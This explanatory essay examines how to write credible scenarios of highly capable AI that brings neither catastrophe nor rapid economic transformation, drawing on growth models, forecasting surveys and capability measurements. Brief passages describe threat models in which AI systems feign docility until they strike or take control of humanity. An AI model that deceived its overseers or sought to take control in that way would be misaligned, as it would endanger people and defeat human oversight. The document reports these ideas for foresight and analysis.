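# Writing credible scenarios of highly capable AI without catastrophe or rapid transformation

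## What a scenario of this kind has to explain

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some cognitive work, and many forecasters expect them to do most of it within a few decades. People usually predict that economies and societies will then change faster than they ever have, and that humans will lose control of AI, with disastrous results. A separate literature describes a third possibility, in which AI becomes highly capable, meaning that it matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive tasks, but no catastrophe occurs and change keeps roughly the pace of earlier industrial revolutions.

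The best-known description of such a world is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They make no claim about what comes after that stage.

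### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a course of events that its author offers as possible and internally consistent, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range. A scenario fails if its parts contradict one another or if it leaves out something that would plainly interfere, while a forecaster fails if outcomes repeatedly differ from what the stated probabilities imply. So a scenario can be credible and still unlikely. A story in five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has a probability of about 33 percent, and adding detail can lower that figure but never raise it.

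Policy planners deliberately use scenarios that nobody claims are the most likely. The Centre for Future Generations describes foresight exercises as exploring several plausible futures side by side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, compares this to defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. The review also warns planners against settling on whichever future is comfortable and seems probable. Planners could easily make this mistake with a scenario in which highly capable AI brings neither catastrophe nor rapid transformation.

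Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is partly scenario and partly forecast. They call the world they describe the "median outcome" and say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Taken literally, though, a median implies about a 50% chance of change that is faster or more disruptive than in their scenario.

Such a view is more exact as a conditional forecast, which gives the odds of an outcome assuming that a specified event happens. For example, a forecaster might say that if AI can do most economically valuable work by 2035, there is a 60 percent chance that world output grows by less than 5 percent in every year of the following decade. This separates uncertainty about whether such AI will exist from uncertainty about what it would do.

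### Capability, deployment, transformation

Forecasters often talk past each other because they are dating different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- **Capability** exists from the first time that some system can do the thing in question, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment** comes when people have built that capability into widely used products or ways of working.
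- **Transformation of society** begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

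The calm scenario depends on a long gap between the stages, and history offers some support for one. The productivity gains of electrification appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues do not think planners can count on the same lag for AI. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough system might also help with its own deployment. Anyone writing a calm scenario therefore has to justify how long the gap lasts.

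### Why a calm world with such AI is surprising

The difficulty comes from an argument that needs few premises.

1. Highly capable AI can do most of the cognitive work that skilled people do.
2. Research is cognitive work. So is running a firm, and so is the planning by which anyone turns a goal into a series of actions.
3. Software is cheap to copy. Once one system can do this work, a great many can do it at the same time.
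4. If they do research, technology improves faster and output rises. Part of the output pays for more AI, which does more research, and where the subject of the research is AI itself, each copy also gets better.
5. If they pursue goals, and those goals differ from what their owners want, people face opponents who plan at least as well as they do and far outnumber them.
6. So either everything speeds up or control slips away, unless something stops both.

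*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, sets out an economic argument that AI could greatly accelerate growth. On this account, growth accelerated for thousands of years until about 1880 because new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger population, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI that could replace human labour in production and research would restore this feedback, with AI systems in the place of people. Many ordinary growth models give the same result if machines can substitute very well for workers. Davidson nonetheless found explosive growth this century "plausible but far from certain", partly because a few tasks that resist automation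 could hold back the rest.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the case more strongly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, its members say they expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and emerge with abilities that make the calm view's list of limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily, because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy a system rather than when a laboratory develops it. The main question is whether the limits on deployment would apply to any AI or only to AI as weak as today's.

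It is not obvious whether a scenario of steady growth needs more justification than one of rapid transformation. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through several inventions that people at the time thought revolutionary, so anyone who expects that to end needs to explain why. Over a longer span, though, steady growth is unusual. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. He would trust the steady trend more for the near future and give the accelerating one increasing weight over longer periods. This modestly supports a calm scenario that reaches only a few years past the arrival of highly capable AI, but the support weakens with every decade the scenario adds.

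A brake is whatever a scenario's author relies on to explain why highly capable AI does not lead to catastrophe or rapid transformation. It may be a task that AI cannot speed up, slow adoption by firms and public bodies, research that gets harder as it advances, or safeguards that keep AI systems under control. People may also choose to hold the technology back, as in the scenario *AI 2040*.

### Two claims, four combinations

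"No catastrophe" and "no rapid transformation" are separate claims, because catastrophe and rapid transformation can each happen without the other. Catastrophe means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Rapid transformation means that output, work and institutions change within years as much as they changed over decades in earlier industrial revolutions.

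*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, is an early attempt to sort the possible outcomes. It divides them by whether AI fizzles out and, if it doesn't, whether civilisation recognisably continues. In "AI-Fizzle", AI disappoints as nuclear power disappointed its early admirers. In the calm world, "Futurama", AI does many expert tasks at a small fraction of the human cost, sometimes better than any human, but remains a tool, and the change is no larger than the industrial revolution. "AI-Dystopia" has the same technology, but it is used for surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. In "Singularia", AI improves itself without human help and treats people as a benevolent god would, while in "Paperclipalypse" equally independent AI wipes them out.

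AI-Fizzle is calm, but it contains no highly capable AI, so it leaves nothing to explain. AI-Dystopia also counts as calm under both definitions unless its oppression becomes permanent, so a world without catastrophe or rapid transformation may still be a bad one.

Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities, but the forecasting site Metaculus later turned their list into a question that resolves in 2050. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters had by August 2025 given Futurama 29.9 percent, AI-Dystopia 26.3 and Singularia 18.3. More than half the probability thus went to worlds in which AI succeeds and civilisation goes on in recognisable form. Nobody has a track record on a question like this, so the forecasts are better evidence of what forecasters find believable than of what will happen. One commenter on the forum LessWrong,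 under *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objected that the post only lists outcomes and offers little insight for actual work on AI. That objection is fair for the present purpose, because Aaronson and Barak describe Futurama without explaining why AI that can do the work of experts stays a tool, or how many years their revolution takes.

The four combinations, with an example of each:

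| | No rapid transformation | Rapid transformation |
|---|---|---|
| **No catastrophe** | The world of *AI as Normal Technology* | Singularia |
| **Catastrophe** | Paperclipalypse | *AI 2027*, in its worse branch |

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, combines rapid transformation with the risk of catastrophe. According to the summary in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within about two years, and an arms race between the United States and China follows. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes the scenario as ending with superhuman AI that "may discard humanity or turn us into mindless pets".

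Paperclipalypse may look out of place in the table, but the economy before the disaster could look entirely ordinary. Aaronson and Barak describe AI systems that pretend to be docile tools, like those in Futurama, until they strike, and that improve themselves so quickly that people might not notice. Until then, someone in the lower left cell would have seen the same growth figures as someone in the upper left.

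This is why one brake rarely explains the absence of both catastrophe and rapid transformation. If hospitals take fifteen years to adopt an AI system, medicine changes more slowly, but the system could still misbehave inside the laboratory that built it. Perfect control would prevent that misbehaviour, but obedient AI doing research day and night would still raise growth. An author can look for a brake that acts on both, such as a reason why AI cannot much speed up its own improvement. Otherwise the scenario needs at least two explanations, and all of them have to hold.

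### How fast is rapid?

The word "calm" is vague, and some critics think defenders of calm scenarios have stretched it. Narayanan expects AI to automate a broad range of tasks and growing portions of whole occupations. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes that alone as highly abnormal. Two measures make the dispute more precise.

The usual threshold for explosive growth is an increase in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. A stricter version, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), counts a year only if output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If output falls from 100 to 70 and then recovers to 95, it has grown by 36 percent in the year of recovery but is still below its earlier peak. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea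 and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, with those who find growth of 30 percent a year plausible. Ten years at that rate would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the other yardstick in 2018 to define a slow "takeoff", the passage from AI of small influence to AI of overwhelming influence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. AI Impacts (2020), in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, checked the same four-to-one ratio against estimates of world output since prehistory. It found only two apparent exceptions, in which output doubled in some number of years without first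 doubling over a period four times as long. Both fell before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse.

"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's slow takeoff. At 3 percent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Either result of Christiano's test lies far outside the calm world, so a scenario's author must claim that neither doubling happens within the period described. An economy could complete Christiano's slow takeoff by growing 19 percent a year for four years without ever reaching 30 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would stay below both thresholds and still double about every seven years, so promising only to keep growth under 30 percent commits the author to very little.

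Growth figures can also give late warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may advance gradually and still barely register in output until it is close to overtaking everything else. As an invented example, suppose AI accounts for 0.1 of an economy of 100 and grows tenfold each year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output is about 116 after two years, 209 after three and more than 1,100 after four. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the second year, when output is only about a quarter higher than four years earlier. On Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed. A few years without unusual growth would therefore be expected under both the calm scenario and some of its rivals.

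### Whose view this is

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups by the model of technical change behind their predictions. *Scaling maximalists* expect present methods, with more computing power and small improvements, to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They also tend to expect it to spread rapidly through the economy, and *AI 2027* is the most detailed public statement of their position. *Paradigm shift advocates* think that AGI requires new ideas. Some expect targeted innovations to suffice by the 2030s or 2040s, while others, who see deeper faults in current systems, expect AGI in the 2050s or later. *Economic sceptics* may accept that AGI-level systems will appear, even soon, but deny that such systems will quickly transform the economy. The obstacles they cite are physical (factories, robots), organisational (firms must rearrange their work before they benefit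 from a new tool) and political (regulation, resistance from workers, public backlash). They typically place the transformation in the 2040s or later.

The calm scenario represents the view of economic sceptics, who accept that AI will be highly capable by 2035 and so must explain why its effects are limited. Paradigm shift advocates can describe a quiet 2035 without such an explanation, because they think capable AI will not have arrived by then. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat economic scepticism as a separate dimension of disagreement, not as the slow end of a single scale from early to late.

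The economic sceptics, however, argue only against rapid transformation. Slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology into regular use, does not by itself keep people in control of existing systems. Sarma and colleagues note that some observers are particularly worried by quick progress in the laboratory combined with slow diffusion, because people outside would see little of what the systems could do until someone decided to deploy them.

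## Describing what the AI can do apart from what it changes

The writer of a calm scenario has to describe what the AI can do in terms that a reader can check before learning what happens next. Defining highly capable AI as AI that has replaced most office workers rules out a calm scenario. A writer can also keep a scenario calm by introducing a brilliant AI and then making it unreliable or expensive whenever the plot requires, but this replaces it with a weaker AI. Neither approach shows whether a strong AI could leave the world much as it was.

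### What a statement of capability has to fix

- Which tasks the AI can do.
- How well it does them, and compared with whom: an average worker, a good professional or the best person alive.
- How reliably, including how often it fails without anyone noticing.
- What each task costs, compared with paying a person.
- How much human help it needs to break up the work, supply the background and check the result.
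- Whether it can act in the physical world through robots or only through a computer.

Short descriptions usually cover one or two of these. For instance, one group of scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* assumes AI that outperforms humans at "a minority of cognitive tasks". That gives a rough range of tasks and a level of performance, but a reader can't tell whether the minority includes programming or scientific research, or what the work would cost.

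Suppose a scenario has an AI that beats every human programmer on tests by 2030, yet software firms employ as many programmers in 2035 as before. If the writer hasn't specified the AI's cost or reliability, either could be the explanation. The AI may use 2,000 dollars of computing on each test problem, while a programmer costs a few hundred dollars a day. Or it may get each step of a job right 95 percent of the time, so a twenty-step project with nobody correcting mistakes succeeds only 36 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if each step were 99 percent reliable. Another possible explanation is that the tests came with exact instructions, which real customers rarely give.

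Each of these explanations may be true of some AI system, but each replaces the AI that the reader accepted at the start with a weaker one. For a scenario without upheaval to be informative, the writer has to grant that the AI is cheap, reliable and able to work alone, and then find something else that holds change back, such as a law that requires a human engineer to sign off on the code.

A writer could truthfully describe the same AI system by very different task lengths, depending on the success rate chosen. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In the second half of 2025, the best systems completed tasks of just over two hours about half the time. They reached an 80 percent success rate only when the tasks were as short as 25 minutes.

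### The OECD's four paths to 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, the economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries. They treat all four as plausible, from a plateau at about the level AI had reached when they wrote to AI that broadly surpasses human abilities. They place the paths on the OECD's trial AI Capability Indicators, scales that compare AI with people one ability at a time.

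Only the accelerating path clearly contains highly capable AI. A calm story set on the stalling or slowing path, like AI-Fizzle, needs no brake. The continuing path is harder to classify. If the trend up to 2025 held, AI would complete well-defined software tasks lasting several days by 2030, but nobody knows how well that progress would transfer to fields with less training data and no clear right answers. Such an AI might match skilled people in programming and mathematics but fall well short of them in law or management, so whether it does "most cognitive tasks" depends on which tasks the writer lists.

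The stalling path is already out of date as a description of 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a task length of about three and a half hours at 50 percent success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), also from METR, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version of that tier.

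There is little sign of the slowing path either. The length of software tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success doubled about every seven months up to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute reported a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

Progress could still stall or slow before the end of 2030, but from a much higher level than when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. A writer who picks a slower path now has to say how capable AI already is in late 2026. It is highly capable at mathematical problems whose answers people can check. The case that it is reliable and can work independently is weaker, because succeeding half the time is poor for a professional, and METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people.

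### A survey that fixes capability first

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast AI capability and its effects separately. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the American public. Only about 3 percent of the experts they invited finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

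Every respondent read descriptions of three paths for AI by the end of 2030. The main differences are these:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, rarely a new solution | Automated laboratories, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | Years of research shrink to months, weeks or days |
| Programming | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance programmer does better |
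| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels fit for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize calibre |
| Managing | Well-defined errands of up to an hour | Projects of several days, with suppliers and budgets | Companies, at the level of very good chief executives |
| Physical work | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | Robots do so in any American home at human speed, and robotaxis drive anywhere a person can | Robots do the full range of skilled factory work, and housework in any home in the world |

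A capability counts only if some AI system can do the task inexpensively and reliably. The computing must cost no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same working time, and the system must normally be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. The researchers also told respondents that the paths describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using it.

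The rapid path therefore specifies all six points on the list above, which few published scenarios do. It still leaves an important gap, because the cost rule sets only an upper limit. The rule allows AI that costs as much as a person, which would save an employer nothing, as well as AI at a hundredth of that price, which could disrupt an industry.

Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would pick each path as the best match. On average, economists gave 38.6 percent to the slow path, 47.4 percent to the moderate one and 14.0 percent to the rapid one. AI experts gave the rapid path an average of 16.1 percent, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Opinion may have moved while the survey was running. When a separate panel took a shorter version in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid path 20 percent,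 compared with 10 percent in the main survey.

If METR's tests are a fair guide to freelance work, AI had reached the slow path's standard for programming by the spring of 2026, more than four years early. The tests probably overstate how well AI does freelance work, and they don't cover robots.

### What respondents expected under the rapid path

Respondents forecast American growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) and the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households. For comparison, growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, participation was 62.6 percent in January 2025, and the richest tenth held 71.2 percent of wealth in 2023. Each cell gives the median forecast and, in brackets, the 80 percent range. The typical respondent saw a one in ten chance of a result below the range and the same chance of one above it.

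| Rapid path, percent | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, 2025–29 | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 3.7 (2.2–6.5) | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) |
| Growth per year, 2045–49 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |
| Participation, 2030 | 59.3 (54.7–62.3) | 60.0 (55.0–64.2) | 59.0 (54.0–63.0) | 60.2 (56.7–63.8) |
| Participation, 2050 | 55.0 (45.5–61.0) | 54.0 (45.7–61.3) | 54.6 (46.8–63.0) | 58.0 (53.3–62.5) |
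| Wealth of richest tenth, 2030 | 75.0 (69.8–80.4) | 75.0 (69.6–80.0) | 74.4 (69.5–79.4) | 75.0 (70.0–80.2) |
| Wealth of richest tenth, 2050 | 80.0 (69.9–85.2) | 80.1 (70.0–90.0) | 75.0 (65.0–85.0) | 80.0 (73.0–85.3) |

Without assuming any particular path, economists expected growth of 2.5 percent a year in both periods. Karger and colleagues calculate that the rapid path would make the American economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would be at that rate. Labor force participation of 55 percent would be the lowest since the government began measuring it in the 1940s. The researchers attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest mostly to ageing and other trends that economists expect in any case. These are large changes, but every group's median growth forecast is far below the 19 percent a year at which an economy doubles in four years, let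 alone 30 percent.

The growth figures for 2025–29 deserve little weight here because that period ends at the beginning of 2030, and the rapid path requires the AI to exist only by the end of 2030. Respondents were in effect forecasting growth in the run-up to that AI. The figures for 2045–49 bear on the calm scenario, since by then rapid-path AI would have existed for about fifteen years.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, sorts the economists' written reasons into four groups. The most common was slow and uneven adoption. Economists noted that decades passed between the arrival of electricity, cars and personal computers and a measurable gain in productivity, and they expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in some sectors. Others named forces that would lower growth regardless of AI, such as trade wars, climate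 change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Some thought rapid AI progress might bring war, social collapse or loss of control over AI, any of which would shrink the economy.

### Do experts disagree about the AI or about its effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters who expect modest growth and those who expect explosive growth mostly accept the same economic reasoning. They differ about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how easily its work can replace human work.

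Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread. Imagine drawing one future at random. First pick a path according to the average probabilities, then pick a forecaster, then draw an outcome from the range that this forecaster gave for that path. If Y is the outcome, R the path and I the forecaster, and E stands for an average, then

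Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid path and for their overall forecast, so the researchers calculated the rest as a single slow-or-moderate path.

| Share of variance among economists, percent | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
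| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome, given the path | 78.7 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 79.0 |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the outcome, given the path | 16.1 | 19.4 | 39.7 | 19.0 |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the path | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Disagreement between forecasters about the path | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Most of the spread in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, and their disagreement about AI's effects is more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about which path AI capability will take. AI experts show the same pattern. Economists do disagree about capability. A quarter of them gave the rapid path a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more, but a difference of that size made little difference to their growth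 forecasts. The February panel's results support this, because its economists thought the rapid path more likely and still forecast similar growth under it (4.0 percent a year in 2045–49, against 3.5).

However, this result depends on respondents expecting the rapid path to have little effect on growth. If one forecaster gives that path a 10 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, but both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.1 points. One point is about what the economists' 2030 answers imply. If both think it would add 15 points, their forecasts differ by 1.5 points. Nearly everyone in the sample expected a small effect, so disagreement about capability could not have affected their forecasts much.

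The row about effects also hides some disagreement about AI. The paths specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the next twenty years. One respondent wrote that the state of AI in 2030 has "very little bearing" on its state in 2050, apart from setting a minimum. Two people who picture different AI in 2045 will give different growth forecasts for the same path, and the method counts that as a dispute about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have pictured different mixtures of skills under one label. They think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations departed from the definitions in broadly similar ways.

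Cunningham's view fits the published literature better than it fits Karger and colleagues' sample. Acemoglu's estimate of a very small productivity gain assumes modest AI over the coming decade, while the models of explosive growth that the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed in 2023 assume AI that automates both production and research. The two camps largely agree about the mechanisms but apply them to different technologies. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss people with the most extreme expectations of AI. The camps may therefore disagree about AI itself, as Cunningham says, but economists who consider the same fairly capable AI still disagree about its effects.

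### Did respondents take the rapid path seriously?

It is strange that respondents expected AI able to run companies, compress years of research into weeks and do any household repair to add only about one percentage point to American growth. They may have had good reasons, or they may never really have imagined the AI described to them.

There is evidence that the economists thought about their answers. They spent eight hours on the survey on average, and the researchers paid them for their time and offered prizes for the best explanations. Their answers are also consistent with one another. Under the rapid path, they expected people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours by 2030 and 62 percent by 2050, compared with 10 and 40 percent in their overall forecasts. Someone who expects people to work more than a third of their hours without generative AI in 2050 has a definite reason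 to expect moderate growth, whether or not the reason is correct.

Other answers are harder to reconcile with the description. Economists expected business and analytical jobs to make up about 20 percent of the labour force in 2050 under the rapid path, almost exactly today's share, although the path's definition means that no bookkeeper or paralegal could outperform AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical charts in the survey. They also report that respondents who departed from the descriptions most often assumed faster progress in cognitive skills and slower progress in robotics, so these respondents were forecasting the effects of a different AI from the one described. One superforecaster described the numbers as "just guesses".

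The economists' reasons can be checked against the definition. An ageing population and low immigration slow growth by leaving too few workers, but under the rapid path machines can do most of the missing workers' jobs, so this reason is much weaker. Power stations and data centres take years to build, which could hold growth down in the early 2030s but explains less about why growth would be low in 2045. No rich country has sustained growth above 10 percent, which is a good reason for caution about explosive forecasts but does not explain what would keep growth lower. War or loss of control would lower growth, but a forecast that is low for that reason does not support a calm scenario.

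That leaves slow adoption and the work that AI does not speed up. Both could apply to AI as capable as the survey describes, and slow adoption might just last until 2050 if electricity is the right comparison. The medians are good evidence that economists believe these factors slow growth, but weak evidence of how much, since the survey did not ask respondents to estimate the effect of each. A follow-up could ask what share of research, care and construction AI would be doing in 2045 under the rapid path. Respondents who answered "very little" would need to explain why employers had ignored a cheap and reliable substitute for fifteen years. Those who answered "most of it" and still forecast 3.5 percent would need to explain how the remaining tasks could hold back growth from all the others.

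## Why output can grow slowly when AI does much of the work

Output may grow slowly even if AI is cheap, reliable and used everywhere, because some work gets no faster. Suppose an architect takes two months to design a house and builders take ten months to build it. An AI that designs the house in a minute cuts the project from twelve months to ten, and an AI that is better at design can't shorten it further. Economists call the building work a bottleneck, or a weak link. The claim that weak links hold back the whole economy is the main economic argument for a calm scenario.

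### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A standard formula from growth economics captures most of the argument:

Y = [s·A^ρ + (1−s)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is total output, which equals 1 before AI arrives. The share of tasks that AI does is s, weighted by what the economy used to spend on them, and A is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of those tasks. Output from the other tasks stays the same. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is near zero, the extra work adds almost nothing, just as one building crew with a hundred house designs still builds only one house. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = A^s, and more of any one kind of work can raise output without limit.

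Suppose AI does half of all tasks and gets 100 times as much out of them, with σ = 0.5. Then ρ is −1, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.505, and output is 1 ÷ 0.505, or 1.98. A hundredfold improvement in half the economy's work therefore roughly doubles output, which is growth of 7 percent a year if it happens over ten years. The table shows the results for other values, with average annual growth over ten years in brackets.

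| AI 100 times as productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 50 percent of tasks | 1.3 times (3%) | 2.0 times (7%) | 10 times (26%) |
| AI does 90 percent | 2.7 times (10%) | 9.2 times (25%) | 63 times (51%) |
| AI does 99 percent | 7.2 times (22%) | 50 times (48%) | 95 times (58%) |

The AI is equally productive at its tasks in every cell. With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks left to people, even infinitely productive AI would raise output only from 1.98 to 2. A calm scenario therefore depends much more on σ and the share of tasks left to people than on how productive the AI is.

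The formula leaves out how fast output rises and what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. A bottleneck limits how far output rises, not how quickly it gets there. A doubling that looks ordinary over twenty years, at 3.5 percent a year, is a rapid transformation over four. The formula also, in effect, leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining half of the tasks and did them equally well, output would rise to 3.9 times its starting level, or grow about 15 percent a year over the decade. With AI doing 90 percent of tasks, it would rise to 53 times its starting level. So a scenario with low growth also relies on displaced workers finding it hard to change occupation.

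Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that infinitely productive machines would multiply GDP by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is now the share of GDP that goes to the automated work. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so doing all of it at no cost would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower. Cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, GDP would rise to 3.4 times its old level.

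Nobody has measured σ well enough to choose between those figures. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Other economists use 0.5, which originally comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and published estimates range from below 1 to above it. All of these estimates are based on how firms responded to past technologies. An employer with very cheap AI may reorganise the work so that the task that still needs a person matters less, as a builder might switch to factory-made houses that need fewer people on site. That would raise the effective σ over time. A calm scenario that runs for decades has to assume that σ stays low even after people have had years to work around the bottleneck.

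### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into scenarios is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. Charles Jones also wrote the weak-links paper with Tonetti. The working paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and co-author Peter McCrory said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they "are not predetermined".

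Their model of the American economy has four parts:

- Production. Firms give each piece of work to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and σ is 0.5. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers.
- Capital. Owners supply 3 percent more machines, buildings and computers for every 1 percent rise in the rent these earn.
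- Research. A set share of GDP pays for research, so a richer economy finds new ideas slightly faster.
- The labour market. Displaced office workers look for jobs, mostly in other occupations, and the search takes time. Wages in cognitive occupations fall only gradually, so firms lay people off in the meantime.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of paid work and handled a tenth of that. The rows through new human tasks are the main assumptions about 2030, and the rows below are results.

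| Start of 2030, percent | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human work that AI can affect | – | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Part of that work for which people use AI | – | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain where they use it | – | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks, relative to tasks automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP above its path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
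| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, compares the modest scenario to the economic effect of the internet. The substantial scenario is a borderline case of rapid transformation. Its growth is faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, but far from explosive. However, labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980, and change on that scale separates a rapid transformation from a calm one.

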